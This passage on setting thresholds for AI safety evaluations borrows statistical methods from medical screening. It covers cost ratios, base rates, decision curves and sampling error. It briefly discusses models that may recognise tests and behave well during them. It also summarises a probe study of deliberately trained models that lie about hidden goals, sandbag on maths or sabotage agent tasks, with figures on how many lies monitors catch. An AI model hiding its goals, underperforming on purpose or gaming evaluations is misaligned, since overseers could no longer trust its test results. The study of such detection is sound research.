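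The crossing at −5.0 is out of range, but if the unsafe group's standard deviation were 20 instead of 10, the curves would cross at 0.7 and 17.6. A system that never responded unsafely would score 0, where the unsafe curve is 1.5 times as high as the safe one. A rule that assigns each system to the group with the higher curve would fail this system even though it has the best possible score.

Cutoff *c* has a similar problem if someone applies its definition instead of its formula. With the same unsafe standard deviation of 20, a system scoring 4 is 1.5 standard deviations from the safe mean and only 1.3 from the unsafe mean, so it counts as closer to the unsafe group under the definition. The same is true of every system scoring below 5, and about one safe system in ten would fail for this reason.

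The problem is worse if the safe group has the wider curve. If we swap the original standard deviations, so that the safe group's is 10 and the unsafe group's is 4, the curves cross at 22.6 and 45.0. The literal rule would then pass a system that responds unsafely to 50% of prompts.

Published norms can produce a second crossing too. *A workplace Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) intervention*, a trial with healthcare staff, used a questionnaire on psychological distress. The norms were a mean of 1.938 and a standard deviation of 0.463 for the general population, and 5.3 and 4.2 for depression. Normal curves with these figures cross at 2.94 and at 0.85. A person who reported no distress would be about 300 times as likely to be depressed as not, according to the heights of the curves. The trial avoided this problem because it used cutoff *b*. The general population's standard deviation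 is so small that the two sets of norms may come from different ways of scoring the questionnaire, but the formulas include no check for that.

Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, argue that people should use the likelihood ratio much more than they do, even when this requires more than one threshold. They rely on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that failing the systems with the highest likelihood ratios catches at least as many unsafe systems as any other rule with the same false-fail rate.

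In one of their examples, scores range from 0 to 3. The first population is spread evenly, while 1/18 of the second scores between 0 and 1, 10/18 between 1 and 2, and 7/18 between 2 and 3. A single cutoff at 2, with higher scores flagged, catches 39% of the second population and wrongly flags a third of the first. Flagging scores between 1 and 2 instead produces the same number of false alarms and catches 56% of the second population.

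AI models could produce a pattern like this if some unsafe models recognise tests and behave well during them. A near-perfect score might then be a warning sign. Kumarage and colleagues saw the share of risky responses drop from 70.5% in glm-4.7 to 14.5% in its successor, glm-5, and they say they can't tell whether the newer model is better aligned or better at spotting evaluations. But the case for a second threshold should rest on unsafe systems that evaluators have seen scoring near zero, and in the examples above it rests only on the tail of a fitted curve.

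The simplest way to prevent the problem is to decide in advance that lower scores are better and use only the crossing between the two means. The standard formula, as Thiele and Hirschfeld give it, keeps just one of the two solutions. It correctly returns 17.4 for the running example and 22.6 when the standard deviations are swapped. If neither crossing lies between the means, the groups differ more in their spread than in their average, and a single threshold is probably unsuitable.

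A more formal solution is to estimate the two distributions under the constraint that the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) proves that this is equivalent to drawing the convex hull of the ROC curve, like a string pulled tight over the staircase formed by the raw data. *Statistical inference for the two-sample problem under likelihood ratio ordering* (2022) uses the same constraint to estimate both the curve and the best cutoff. But the constraint assumes that the density curves don't cross a second time, so it would also hide a group of unsafe models that had learned to score well.

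### Placing a threshold without normal curves

Evaluators who don't trust the normal curves can use alternatives such as the empirical ROC curve, which comes from trying every threshold on the actual scores and needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so taking the logarithm or square root of every score leaves it unchanged.

The main drawback of the empirical method is imprecision. Thiele and Hirschfeld simulated 108 combinations of distribution, group separation and sample size, with 10,000 samples for each, and measured how far each method's threshold fell from the true optimum. On normal data, the empirical method was about as accurate with 1,000 observations as the normal formula was with 30, and few evaluators will ever have that many reference models.

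The normal formula did badly on skewed data, and collecting more data doesn't fix that. *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* (Thiele and Hirschfeld, 2023) includes a log-normal scenario in which the best threshold is 23.1. The normal formula gives 27.1, even when it uses the exact means and standard deviations of those distributions. A larger sample therefore makes an evaluator more confident in the wrong threshold. With 500 observations, 95% confidence intervals from methods that assumed normality contained the true threshold less than half the time.

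Kernel smoothing is a compromise between these two methods. It replaces each system's score with a small bell curve and adds the curves together, which gives a density for each group without assuming a standard shape. The evaluator has to choose the bandwidth, which is the width of the small curves. A common rule of thumb sets it at 0.9 × min(SD, IQR/1.34) × n^(−1/5), where SD is the standard deviation of the group's scores, IQR is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores), and n is the number of systems in the group. For 20 safe systems with a standard deviation of 4, this is about 2 points.

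Kernel smoothing works badly when many scores are 0. Half of the bell curve around a score of 0 falls below 0, where no system can score. In the suicide data, the rule of thumb also gives a bandwidth of zero for people who had never attempted suicide, because the middle half of their scores are all 0.

Two other options are to smooth the curve of Youden's index instead of the scores, and to average the best thresholds from many random resamples of the data. Both did best on skewed data in the 2020 simulations. Resampling was better for small samples with poorly separated groups, and smoothing the index with a flexible curve was better for larger samples with well-separated groups.

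Logistic regression models the log-odds that a system is unsafe as a straight line, α₀ + α₁x, where x is the score. The line can cross zero only once, so it gives at most one threshold, and fitting it uses every score instead of only those near the threshold. But the fitted odds depend on how many safe and unsafe systems the evaluators tested, so they must subtract the sample's log-odds of being unsafe before finding where the line reaches zero.

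A simulation in *Optimum binary cut-off threshold of a diagnostic test* (Reibnegger and Schrabmair, 2014) shows how much this correction matters. Of 200 patients, 10% were ill, and the test scores were log-normal. The average fitted line was −5.246 + 0.303x, which reaches even odds at a score of 17.3. Correcting for the 10% raises the intercept to −3.049 and lowers the threshold to 10.1, close to the score of 9.2 where the true densities cross.

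The remaining error comes from the straight line, which is exactly right for two normal distributions only if their standard deviations are equal. Reibnegger and Schrabmair varied the share of ill patients from 10% to 90%. With 200 patients, the logistic thresholds averaged 10.0 to 10.1, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 across samples. Maximising Youden's index gave averages of 9.2 to 9.4, which were much closer to the truth, but the standard deviations were 0.8 to 1.1. The logistic thresholds caught 74% of ill patients, compared with 82% to 85% for Youden's index. In a safety evaluation, the same bias would let more unsafe systems pass. Logistic regression also fails when the groups don't overlap, because a steeper line always fits better.

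Evaluators can also transform the scores and then use the normal formulas. If both groups in the running example were log-normal, taking logarithms would make them normal. Calculating *c* from the logarithms and converting it back gives 17.1, where both error rates would be 5.7%. The formula gives 15.7 on the untransformed scores, where the rates would be 8.6% and 3.4%. The true equal-error point doesn't depend on the scale, but the formula gives it only on a scale where both groups are normal.

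The Box-Cox transformation is a more flexible version. It replaces each score y with (y^λ − 1)/λ, or with log y if λ is zero, using the λ that brings the data closest to a normal distribution. Both groups must share one λ, but one value may not suit both. Converting the threshold back to the original scale can also fail. Thiele and Hirschfeld's 2023 paper gives the example of λ = −2 and a transformed value of 4, for which no original score exists.

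Zeros are a problem here too. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts usually add a small constant first. *Approaches to denote treatment outcome* converted each patient's average symptom rating x (on a scale from 0 to 4) to 66 × (x + 0.01)^0.21. Its cutoff of 55 corresponds to an average rating of only 0.41. The constant is somewhat arbitrary, and no transformation can separate systems that all scored zero.

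For violation rates from a few dozen reference systems, transforming the scores is probably the best first step if few of them are zero. If many are zero, the empirical ROC curve is a safer choice, though it is imprecise. Calculating the threshold both ways is a useful check, because a large disagreement would show that the threshold depends on the assumed shape of the distributions.

### Are there two groups at all?

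These methods all need two labelled groups, but AI models may not fall into two distinct kinds. Kumarage and colleagues tested for a natural division in their data. They counted a response as risky if its checklist score exceeded 0.3, then repeated the count with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. As the threshold rose, the share of risky responses declined smoothly for all 11 models, whereas a gap in the scores would have kept the share constant while the threshold moved through it. The ranking of the models hardly changed. They conclude that there is no clear separation between "safe" and "unsafe" behaviour, and that the choice of threshold is "inherently normative".

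This is limited evidence about models, because the thresholds applied to individual responses, and two distinct kinds of model could still produce a smooth spread of response scores. Some of the reported figures must also be wrong. The paper reports that 48.2% of glm-5's responses scored above 0.1, but its main results show warning signs in only 25.8%, and a response with no warning signs scores zero. The main results do suggest that the share of glm-5's responses falls gradually as the score rises, from 25.8% above zero to 14.5% above 0.3 and about 5% above 0.71, but three points can't rule out a gap.

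Kumarage and colleagues describe the 11 models as forming two clusters, but the results fit a continuum at least as well. At the default threshold, five models gave risky responses in less than 36% of scenarios and six did so in more than 46%. The gap between these clusters is 11.1 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 11.9-point gap between GPT-OSS-20B and glm-4.7, which are both in the riskier cluster. With so few models, either gap could easily be due to chance.

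A cutoff on a continuous scale can still be a useful decision rule. Blood pressure varies smoothly across the population, but doctors need a level at which to start treatment. A company likewise has to release a model or hold it back. In *Approaches to denote treatment outcome*, the size of a patient's improvement on the questionnaire tracked clinicians' ratings more closely than categories such as "recovered" did. Sorting patients into categories therefore lost some information, but the categories agreed with the ratings for most patients.

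If danger varies smoothly, however, a system just above the threshold is barely worse than one just below it, and whether a pass counts as "false" depends on where someone drew the line between safe and unsafe. A continuum also makes the reference groups easy to misread. Suppose models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 40, and evaluators label the best quarter safe and the worst quarter unsafe. The safe group then scores from 0 to 10 and the unsafe group from 30 to 40, so any threshold between 10 and 30 sorts the reference systems perfectly. But half of all models score between 10 and 30, and whether they pass depends on where in that range the evaluators put the threshold.

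## How should the threshold move when one error is worse than the other?

The density crossover, 17.4 in the running example, minimises the expected harm from errors only if a percentage point of false passes does as much total harm as a percentage point of false fails. That depends on how bad each error is and how common unsafe candidates are. If 10% of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, a percentage point of false passes is one system and a percentage point of false fails is nine. The crossover is then the best threshold only if one false pass does exactly as much harm as nine false fails. If 1% were unsafe, a false pass would have to do as much harm as 99 false fails, and if 50% were unsafe, the two errors would have to be equally harmful.

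### The general rule

Suppose many candidates have the same score, at which the safe and unsafe curves have heights f₀ and f₁. The number of unsafe candidates with this score is proportional to base rate × f₁, and the number of safe ones to (1 − base rate) × f₀. Passing them all costs base rate × f₁ × the cost of a false pass. Failing them all costs (1 − base rate) × f₀ × the cost of a false fail. Passing is therefore cheaper when

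f₀ / f₁ > (cost of a false pass × base rate) / (cost of a false fail × (1 − base rate))

The left side is how many times likelier the score is for a safe system than for an unsafe one. The right side, R, is how many times likelier it has to be for the candidate to pass. Suppose a false pass is 20 times as bad as a false fail and 10% of candidates are unsafe. R is then 20 × 0.1/0.9, or about 2.2. A score of 14% is 5.5 times as likely for a safe system, which is more than R, so a candidate with that score passes.

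The same rule works with probabilities. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the version doctors use, which is to treat a patient if the probability of disease is above L/(L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P is the profit from treating a sick one. For a safety evaluation with a cost ratio of 20, this means failing any candidate whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/21, or 4.8%. With a base rate of 10%, a candidate that scores 14 has a 2.0% probability of being unsafe, so it passes.

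*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. The formula adds the benefit of each correct decision to the cost of the corresponding error. The cost of a false pass must therefore mean the whole difference between passing an unsafe system and failing it. If catching a fault would have helped the developer fix the same fault in other models, the cost includes losing that benefit.

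For the running example, taking logarithms gives the same quadratic as for the density crossover, with one extra term:

21x² − 260x − 1833 + 800 ln R = 0

The larger solution is the threshold. Here it is for three cost ratios and three base rates:

| Cost of a false pass, if a false fail costs 1 | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 21.7 | 18.4 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 19.8 | 15.9 | 9.6 |
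| 100 | 17.4 | 12.0 | nothing passes |

With a cost ratio of 20 and a base rate of 1%, the threshold is 19.8, which is more lenient than the density crossover even though a false pass is much worse than a false fail. At this threshold, 15.5% of unsafe systems pass and only 0.7% of safe ones fail. The leniency is reasonable because safe candidates outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false-fail rate would fail many safe systems. With a base rate of 10%, the threshold drops to 15.9, where 8.0% of unsafe systems pass and 6.9% of safe ones fail.

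With a base rate of 50%, the rule taken literally passes only scores from 2.8 to 9.6, because the unsafe group's wider curve crosses the safe group's curve again near zero. An evaluator who has decided in advance that lower scores are better would pass everything below 9.6, but that threshold still fails 54% of safe systems.

In the bottom right corner, R is 100 and no score is good enough to pass. The safe curve is at most 27 times as high as the unsafe one, at a score of 6.2. When R is above 27, even a system with an excellent score is too likely to be an unsafe one that scored well by chance, so the evaluator needs a better test.

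### The base rate matters as much as the cost

R is the number of times worse a false pass is than a false fail, multiplied by the odds that a candidate is unsafe, so misjudging either by the same factor moves the threshold by the same amount. Raising the base rate of unsafe candidates from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, which moves the threshold as far as making a false pass 11 times as bad. Two evaluators who agree that a false pass is 20 times as bad as a false fail, but who assume base rates of 1% and 50%, will set thresholds ten points apart.

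Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast cancer screening. If radiologists follow up every woman whose probability of cancer is above 5%, they catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of women without cancer. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they catch 95% and wrongly flag 50%. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. If one woman in ten has cancer, the lower threshold adds 18 false alarms for each extra cancer found. If one in a hundred does, it adds 198.

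Doctors can estimate the base rate of a disease because, as Swets and colleagues describe, surgery, autopsy or years of follow-up eventually show who had it. Nobody has an equivalent way to find out which AI systems are unsafe. A model that passes its safety tests and never causes any known harm may be safe, or it may not yet have encountered a situation in which it would act dangerously. There have also been few models of any one kind, and the base rate among last year's models may not hold for next year's. As early as 1955, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen complained that publications on psychological tests "virtually never" reported base rates, which made it hard to tell whether a test led to better decisions than the base rate alone would.

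An evaluator who can't estimate the base rate can instead calculate how high it would have to be to change the verdict. With a cost ratio of 20, the candidate with 14% passes as long as fewer than 21% of candidates are unsafe. Judging whether as many as a fifth of candidates are unsafe is much easier than estimating the exact share. If everyone thinks the share is well below a fifth, they don't need to agree on the exact number to pass this candidate.

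### Setting a limit on the worse error

The other main approach doesn't require the evaluator to estimate how much worse one error is than the other, or the base rate of unsafe systems. The evaluator sets a maximum rate for the worse error, then chooses the threshold that makes the other error as rare as possible within that limit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set up hypothesis testing this way. In a safety evaluation, the worse error is usually the false pass.

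If at most 5% of unsafe systems may pass, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the unsafe group, which is 30 − 1.645 × 10, or 13.6. This threshold fails 19% of safe systems. If the limit is 1%, the threshold is 30 − 2.326 × 10, or 6.7, and it fails 79% of safe systems, including the average one. A limit of 0.1% would put the threshold below zero, which is lower than any system can score.

A limit such as "no more than one in twenty systems like these unsafe ones will pass" is easy to state and to check against. Swets and colleagues recommend fixing one error rate when a certain rate is clearly acceptable and a higher one is intolerable. But most risks have no such clear cutoff, and a stricter limit can cause many more false fails. In the running example, tightening the limit from 5% to 1% adds about 15 percentage points of false fails for each percentage point of false passes it removes.

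If the unsafe scores were log-normal rather than normal, with the same mean and standard deviation, the 1% limit would put the threshold at 13.4 instead of 6.7, and 20% of the safe group would fail instead of 79%. An evaluator with twenty unsafe systems has almost no data to tell which distribution is right.

The base rate still matters when the threshold is set without it. Suppose an evaluator applies the 5% limit to 1,000 candidates. If 10 of them are unsafe, 185 safe systems fail and 0.5 unsafe ones pass on average. If 500 are unsafe, 94 safe systems fail and 25 unsafe ones pass. With the same limit, the evaluator has accepted about 370 false fails per false pass in the first case and fewer than 4 in the second.

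### What strict thresholds cost on prostate slides

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) examines when pathologists can skip an extra laboratory stain. Pathologists order the stain when they can't tell from an ordinary slide whether tissue is cancerous. It takes time and money, and the tissue often turns out to be benign. Blilie and colleagues ran an AI model on slides from three laboratories, using only cases where the pathologist had ordered the stain. The model estimated the probability of cancer, and any slide above a threshold would still get the stain. A missed cancer corresponds to a false pass, and a needless stain to a false fail.

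They tried thresholds from 0.50 down to 0.01. The specificity in the table is the share of benign slides that the model correctly cleared:

| Laboratory | Cancers missed at 0.50 | Specificity at 0.50 | Cancers missed at 0.01 | Specificity at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 9 of 105 | 93.0% | 0 | 80.6% |
| France | 3 of 46 | 95.5% | 0 | 71.2% |
| Switzerland | 10 of 99 | 83.1% | 0 | 52.3% |

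Across the three laboratories, the strict threshold caught 22 more cancer slides and sent 52 more benign slides for staining, or about 2.4 extra stains for each extra cancer slide. The benefit is smaller than it first appears, because when pathologists re-examined the 22 slides, they judged that 18 showed at most a minimal low-grade cancer. But three showed high-grade cancers, and catching even one of those justifies many extra stains.

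At the strict threshold needed for perfect sensitivity, the model cleared four in five of the benign Norwegian slides but only about half of the Swiss ones. Some of its training data came from the Norwegian laboratory, though from different patients, and none came from the French or Swiss laboratories or scanners. More of the Swiss slides were also cancerous, so fewer stains could be avoided there. The threshold would have avoided 44% of stains in Norway, 42% in France and 21% in Switzerland.

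The French slides didn't need such a strict threshold. At 0.4 the model already caught every cancer there, and lowering the threshold to 0.01 only sent 16 more benign slides for staining. A single threshold for several populations has to suit the most difficult one, which causes more false alarms in the others. An AI developer could also face more false alarms if its safe systems score a little worse than the safe group that the evaluators happened to test.

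Blilie and colleagues chose the thresholds using these same slides and reported no margins of error, so the zeros in the table don't guarantee that 0.01 would miss nothing elsewhere. The 0.01 threshold also doesn't transfer to other models. They repeated the analysis with a classifier built on UNI, a general-purpose model for pathology images. Its scores put the French slides in nearly the right order, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.966, but they were on a different scale, so a threshold of 0.01 flagged every benign French slide.

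### A good ROC curve with a low catch rate

Sometimes evaluators choose to limit false alarms. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, studied how to detect sabotage and lying with probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One of their tests used eight model organisms, AI models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. Each had a hidden goal and denied it when asked. One invented citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. The probe had to distinguish these false denials from honest ones, in which the same model denied a goal it didn't have.

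The median area under the ROC curve was 0.91 across the eight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues then set a threshold for each model so that the probe would flag no more than 2% of that model's honest answers. At that threshold, the median recall (sensitivity) was 0.40, so the probe typically missed most of the lies.

These two numbers are consistent. If lies and honest answers had normally distributed scores with equal standard deviations, an area under the curve of 0.91 would imply a recall of 0.44 at a 2% false-alarm rate. Under the same assumption, catching 95% of lies would mean flagging 40% of honest answers. Because this area averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, it's a poor guide to performance at a strict one.

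Ranking detectors by the area under the ROC curve can put them in the wrong order. On a model that secretly promoted itself, the probe had an area of 0.90 and caught 17% of the lies. On one that secretly assumed its user was a woman, the probe had an area of only 0.81 but caught 48%. For the self-promoting model, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and measuring how strongly it leaned towards admitting a lie. This method had almost the same area as the probe, 0.91, but caught 43% of the lies.

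The share of lies caught ranged from 5% to 94% across the eight models. The 5% was for a model that deliberately did badly at maths in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this model may not have believed it had a hidden goal, in which case its denials weren't lies. The probes were much better at detecting sabotage by AI agents than at detecting lies, with areas of up to 0.987 on one benchmark, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. Again, the area understated the practical difference. With a 1% limit on false alarms, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of one agent's sabotaging steps than a text monitor did.

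A 2% limit on false alarms can be reasonable even when missed lies could be dangerous, because monitors check individual answers and probably few of those are lies. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a monitor with a recall of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 2% would raise about 50 false alarms for every lie it caught. Loosening the limit to catch more lies could easily produce more alarms than anyone could investigate. A test that decides whether to release a whole model produces far fewer results, so its false-alarm rate can be much higher.

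### Who sets the costs?

Developers and regulators have different incentives when deciding how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. A developer bears most of the harm from a false fail, through delay and lost revenue, while the harm from a false pass may fall largely on other people. A developer deciding alone is therefore likely to give false passes less weight relative to false fails than the public would. A regulator has the opposite incentive, because people will blame it for a disaster it allowed but will rarely notice a useful system it held back.

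Blilie and colleagues suspect something similar among pathologists, who may order so many stains because they all fear missing a cancer and most have no part in managing their department's budget. Between 40% and 59% of the stained slides at the three laboratories turned out to be benign.

People who set thresholds often don't state how bad they consider each error. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, points out that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio of benefits to harms behind their thresholds, or don't know that they are using one. This makes it unclear whether the threshold reflects the values of the people it affects.

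AI researchers make the same kind of choice without using numbers. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested filters that sort text into safe and harmful, using material from Southeast Asia. When annotators couldn't reach a clear majority, they labelled the text "sensitive". The filters had no such category, so the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful, reasoning that a chatbot can still handle a delicate question carefully, whereas a risky response may already contain the harm. They judged missing a harmful response to be worse than missing a doubtful prompt, and that judgment affects every filter's score.

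The harm from a false fail is easy to overlook because it is less visible. The developer loses time and may spend months retraining a model that had nothing wrong with it. The public loses the model's benefits and may go on using an older, less safe system. A test that fails most safe systems will also lose credibility. If developers know that 79% of safe systems fail, they learn very little from a fail and will press for exceptions.

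The harm from a false fail depends mostly on what happens next. CREATE (2022), a research centre that studies terrorism risk, describes algorithms that can send an air passenger for extra screening or put someone on a no-fly list. A false alarm that leads to extra screening delays the passenger by a few minutes, while one that leads to a no-fly listing stops them from flying, so the listing should require a higher score. Likewise, a safety test that only triggers a closer examination can have a much stricter threshold than one that blocks a release.

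*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease from the reliability and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of treatment. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders the test between the two, and treats above the upper one. A safety evaluator could likewise set a grey zone, a band of scores in which a system gets more testing before it passes or fails.

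### The objection that the costs are guesses

Nobody has measured how much worse it is to release an unsafe AI model than to hold back a safe one. Medicine has a similar problem. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy, says that the profit and loss from medical decisions are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says that their ratio is typically subjective and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. A critic can reasonably object that a threshold of 15.9 looks scientific but is calculated from a made-up figure for how much worse one error is than the other.

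Swets and colleagues note that people who can't estimate how bad each error is can instead estimate the ratio between them. Asking about actual decisions can also reveal this ratio. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start treatment if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. This implies that they consider failing to treat a clot to be 9 to 19 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have one. Evaluators could similarly ask a panel how high the probability that a model is unsafe would have to be before they would hold it back.

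The panel's members will probably disagree, and decision curve analysis is a way to work with their disagreement. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006, and Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to read the results. The analyst begins with the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. For each plausible value, the analyst calculates

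net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

where w is the odds at the threshold probability. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of serious prostate cancer has odds of 1 to 9, so w is 1/9 and nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found. The analyst then plots net benefit against the threshold probability for each test, and for the two policies that need no test, which are to treat everyone and to treat no one.

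Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical study in which 10% of men have serious cancer and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Among 100 men, the test finds 4 cancers and causes 9 needless biopsies. For the doctor who acts at a 10% risk, the harm of those 9 biopsies equals the benefit of finding one cancer, so the test has a net benefit of 3 cancers per 100 men. Giving everyone a biopsy finds all 10 cancers but causes 90 needless biopsies, so its net benefit is zero. A more worried doctor, who would act at a 5% risk, has a w of 1/19. For this doctor, the net benefit per 100 men is 3.5 cancers with the test and 5.3 with a biopsy for everyone, so the doctor should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

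We can make the same comparison for the running example, where "treating" means failing a system. Medical studies can often take the base rate from their patients, but evaluators have to vary it along with the costs. This table shows the expected cost per 100 candidates, counting a false fail as 1 and a false pass as 20:

| Base rate | Pass everyone | Fail everyone | Threshold at *c* (15.7) | Best single threshold |
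| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20 | 99 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 200 | 90 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 80.4 | 47.7 |

At a base rate of 10%, *c* happens to be almost exactly the right threshold. At 50%, testing with a threshold of *c* is worse than failing every candidate without testing it, even though the area under the ROC curve is 0.97. Even the best threshold for that base rate is only slightly better than failing every candidate, so the test probably wouldn't be worth running.

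Varying the assumptions also shows which verdicts depend on them. The candidate scoring 14% passes under six of the nine combinations of cost ratio and base rate in the earlier table. It fails only if the base rate is 50% and a false pass costs at least 20 times as much as a false fail, or if the base rate is 10% and a false pass costs 100 times as much. A system scoring 8% fails only under the one combination where no system passes, and a system scoring 25% fails under all nine. For these last two systems, there is little point in arguing at length about the exact cost ratio.

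Evaluators need to justify their range of assumptions, because someone who wants a particular verdict can choose a range that produces it. Vickers and colleagues stop their plot at a threshold probability of 20% because, they argue, nobody could reasonably demand a higher risk of serious cancer before accepting a biopsy. Evaluators have no comparable consensus about unsafe AI models, but they can publish the range and their reasons for it before they see the candidate's score, which makes it harder to tailor the range to a verdict.

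Any threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a false pass is than a false fail, even if the evaluator never states one. Vickers and colleagues argue that without a threshold probability, nobody could use a test to make a decision. We can calculate the implied judgement once we assume a base rate. If 10% of candidates are unsafe, an evaluator who chooses *c* because it equalises the error rates is acting as though a false pass were 22.5 times as bad as a false fail. The ratio is 9 for an evaluator who chooses the density crossover and about 240 for one who insists on a 1% false-pass limit.

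## How precise is a threshold drawn from a few systems?

The candidate scored 14% and cutoff *c* is 15.7%, so the candidate passes by 1.7 points. Both numbers are estimates, because the score depends on the choice of prompts and the cutoff on the choice of reference systems. Testing the candidate on more prompts makes its score more precise, but making the cutoff more precise requires more reference systems.

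### How far *c* moves from sample to sample

Suppose the running example's means and standard deviations are the true ones, but evaluators have to estimate them from ten safe systems and ten unsafe ones. Each estimate has a standard error, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the true value. For a mean, the standard error is s/√n. For a standard deviation of normal scores, it is about s/√(2(n − 1)). The formula for *c* gives the effect of each error on the threshold:

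| Estimate | Standard error | Change in *c* per point of error | Resulting error in *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe mean | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe mean | 3.16 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Safe standard deviation | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Unsafe standard deviation | 2.36 | −0.41 | 0.96 |

In normal samples these four errors are independent, so the variance of *c* is the sum of their squares, 3.48. The standard error is the square root of that, 1.9, and a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from about 12 to 19. More than half of the variance comes from estimating the standard deviations, so an evaluator who treats those as known will report an interval that is much too narrow.

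The two groups contribute equally to the error, even though the unsafe scores are much more spread out. This holds for any standard deviations, because *c* depends less on the mean of the more variable group. Evaluators who can test a fixed number of reference systems should therefore split them evenly between the groups. Safe models are usually easier to find, but testing 100 of them alongside ten unsafe ones reduces the standard error only from 1.9 to 1.4.

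One could object that a threshold is a decision, so it can't be uncertain. Evaluators can certainly announce 15.7 and apply it. But they chose *c* because it equalises the error rates at 7.7%, and a threshold calculated from a small sample may do nothing of the kind:

| Systems per group | 95% interval for *c* | True false-pass rate over that interval | True false-fail rate over that interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
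| 10 | 12.1 to 19.4 | 4% to 14% | 30% to 1% |
| 20 | 13.2 to 18.3 | 5% to 12% | 21% to 2% |
| 50 | 14.1 to 17.3 | 6% to 10% | 15% to 3% |
| 100 | 14.6 to 16.8 | 6% to 9% | 13% to 4% |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many systems. Even if the evaluators knew the candidate's score exactly, they would need about 44 systems in each group before a score of 14 fell outside the interval. These figures also assume that scores are normally distributed. If the distributions have long tails, the standard deviations are harder to estimate and the intervals should be wider.

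### Why a tuned threshold looks too good

Suppose the evaluators set the threshold at the lowest score among their ten unsafe systems, so that a system passes only if it scores below all ten. They report a false-pass rate of 0%, but setting the threshold this way guarantees that none of those ten systems passes. A new unsafe system has a 1 in 11 chance of passing, or 9.1%, because any of the eleven is equally likely to have the lowest score.

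Maximising Youden's index on a small sample has the same problem in a milder form. The threshold with the highest index gets it partly by fitting chance features of that sample, which new systems won't share. Calculating *c* from means and standard deviations is less prone to this because it doesn't search for the threshold with the fewest errors.

Research on depression questionnaires shows how large the effect can be. In *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021) pooled 49 studies of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, covering 13,255 women, 1,625 of whom had major depression. When these women were treated as the whole population, a cutoff of 11 or higher maximised Youden's index, with a sensitivity of 78.7% and a specificity of 83.4%. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples at each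 of four sizes and chose the best cutoff in each, as someone with only that sample would have done.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with another questionnaire, the PHQ-9, and 44,503 people from 100 studies in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. The best cutoff in that population was a score of 8 or higher.

| People per sample | Range of "best" cutoffs (Edinburgh) | Samples that found the true best cutoff (Edinburgh) | Sensitivity overstated by (Edinburgh) | Sensitivity overstated by (PHQ-9) |
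| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 to 17 | 30% | 6.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 6 to 16 | 35% | 4.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 6 to 14 | 53% | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 8 to 13 | 71% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |

The PHQ-9 cutoffs varied even more. In samples of 100, they ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave the true best cutoff.

The row for 100 people is the closest to AI evaluation, because a sample that size has only ten or twelve people with depression. Specificity was off by about one point or less on average. Bhandari and colleagues explain that most samples have far fewer people with depression than without it, so shifting the cutoff can raise apparent sensitivity a lot while lowering apparent specificity only a little. An evaluator with ten safe systems and ten unsafe ones has no large group, so both error rates could look lower than they really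 are.

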